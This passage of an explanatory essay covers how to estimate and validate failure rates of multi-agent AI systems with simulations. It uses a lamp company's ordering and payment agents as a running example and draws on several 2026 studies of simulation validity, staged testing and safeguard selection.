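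HalluProp averaged 0.846 and took less than a second, while methods that had to run the team took 53 to 308 seconds. Lin and colleagues also used it to choose which agent to change. Giving the riskiest agent a more cautious role description led to 67.6% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for the best competing method. However, the models were old, and some agents had deliberately vague or misleading roles, which may have made the risky ones easier to spot than in a well-configured team. HalluProp also can't detect a clerk's typing error in the sales records, because it doesn't take them as input.

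AUROC measures how well a program ranks failures above non-failures, so a program can have a good AUROC and still predict losses badly. If you divided every risk score by 100, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the predicted number of failures would be 100 times lower. AUROC also doesn't account for how much money each failure loses, so an order for ten extra lamps counts as much as one for 3,600.

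Ranking can still help a company decide which runs to check, although there will be many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a program flags half of all bad runs and 5% of good ones. With 4 bad runs in every 1,000, it would flag about 2 bad runs and 50 good ones. Checking them all may be acceptable if each check takes a minute. To turn the scores into a forecast, the company would have to group runs with similar scores, count the failures in each group, and assign a cost to each failure.

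### Checking a simulation against reality

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct errors in the simulated world. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured these errors by comparing simulated customers with real people. A GPT-4o agent handled both groups' requests to an online shop, such as returning an order.

Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. On a smaller set of tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with American users by an average of 15.1 percentage points, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of real customers on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated ones, and with 39.0% of real customers on tasks where its success rate with simulated ones was 60%.

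Part of the first gap may be due to chance. The researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and a task that fails all five will sometimes succeed on a sixth. Chance doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, since if anything it would be expected to move those tasks towards the overall average of 67.8%. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats such mismatches as a separate problem from whether a benchmark measures the right skill, because a well-designed task can still have an unrealistic customer.

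The lamp company could first test its simulation on held-out runs. It might set the hand-over rates using data from January to June, then predict how many bad orders its agents placed from July to September. It should hold out whole months rather than random runs, because runs from the same week share records and memories, which would make prediction look easier than it is.

Replaying known incidents could also test the simulation. If it starts from the conditions before the order for 4,000 lamps, some of its runs should end in a similar order. One incident can discredit a simulation in which such an order is almost impossible, but it can't confirm a rate of 4 per 1,000. The designers also know about the incident, so they may have adjusted the simulation until the incident appeared.

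A harder test is to change the model or the layout and predict the result before running the real team. Simulations that merely fit old data will often fail it. For example, the β that Xie and colleagues fitted to a chain would have been far too high for a team in which everyone read everything.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually expose the company to more harm. Testing starts with simplified scenarios, then moves to a realistic but isolated sandbox, a limited pilot with real work and extra human oversight, and finally full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, the company should find out why before going further. They add that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely.

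A pilot may also be too small to check the predicted rate. If the true rate is 4 per 1,000, a pilot of 1,000 orders will produce between one and eight bad payments about 96% of the time. If the true rate is twice as high, the result will still fall in that range about 59% of the time. The company would learn more by also checking the earlier steps, where it should see about 20 wrong forecasts and 10 bad orders. It could also plant more errors in the pilot, as long as someone stops the resulting bad payments.

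To allow for the remaining uncertainty, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger for complex, poorly validated simulations. With a factor of 5, the lamp company would plan for 20 bad payments per 1,000 runs instead of 4. This is sensible, but there is no formula for choosing the factor. If the simulation produced no failures, the multiplied rate is still zero, so the company should instead apply the factor to the highest failure rate consistent with its number of clean runs. A single factor may also be too cautious for some tasks and not cautious enough for others, because simulated customers made some tasks look too hard and others too easy.

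### Whether an unvalidated simulation is worth having

Critics worry that a detailed simulation will persuade people to trust numbers that nobody has checked. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that validation separates a decision-making tool from a "Magic 8 Ball", a toy that gives random answers to questions. It also points out that ordinary accuracy checks don't work for policies that were never adopted, because nobody can observe what they would have done.

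This objection is weaker for AI agents than for people, because the lamp company can run counterfactuals with its own agents. It has to guess only at the parts of the simulation that represent its supplier and customers.

A simulation can be useful without predicting a loss. If a copy of the real payment agent pays for a bad order in the simulation, the company has found a route to failure that it should investigate, however often it would happen in practice. A simulation may also show which of two designs is safer, even if it gets both failure rates wrong.

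*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) simulates agents that create other agents, some of which get permission to act. It states that its studies don't estimate the safety of deployed agents. Each agent with permission has a 0.5% chance of causing harm. If each agent with permission creates an average of 0.6 others with permission, the chance of any harm is 1.2%. If the average is 1.4, the chance is 52%. Making every agent 500 times less likely to cause harm lowers the first figure to 0.0025%, but the second only to 51%, because the simulated group can keep growing forever, whereas a real company would run out of money. The comparison is still a good reason to limit how many agents get permission to act, even if the 0.5% is inaccurate.

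Rankings can be wrong too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation involving AI benchmarks, compared planners that used language models with planners that followed simple rules. The main effect had the same direction with both kinds of planner on 12 of 13 benchmarks, but in one small comparison they gave opposite results for market concentration. The paper also acknowledges that its validation falls short of the best kind, which is predicting new real-world data.

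For the number checks in the financial reports, multiplying the separate rates correctly identifies the first check as the most valuable. But it also predicts that the other two would cut the share of undetected errors from 24.6% to 10.6%, when they cut it only to 23.1%. A company that relied on this calculation might pay for two checks that catch few additional errors.

It is therefore useful to look for assumptions that would reverse a ranking. Suppose the lamp company can afford one of two safeguards, and 2% of forecasts are wrong. Showing the ordering agent the sales records would cut its acceptance of wrong forecasts from 50% to 5%, leaving 0.4 bad payments per 1,000 runs. Having the payment agent compare orders with a separate monthly budget would cut its acceptance of wrong orders from 40% to 10%, leaving 1 per 1,000. The sales records would still be the better choice if 10% of forecasts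 were wrong, because that change multiplies both results by the same factor.

But the sales records don't help if a clerk's typing error in them caused the wrong forecast. In those cases, the rate would stay at 4 per 1,000 with the first safeguard and fall to 1 with the budget check. The budget check becomes the better choice if more than one in six wrong forecasts start in the records. To choose between the two, the company needs to find out where its past errors came from, but it doesn't need a precise forecast of its losses.
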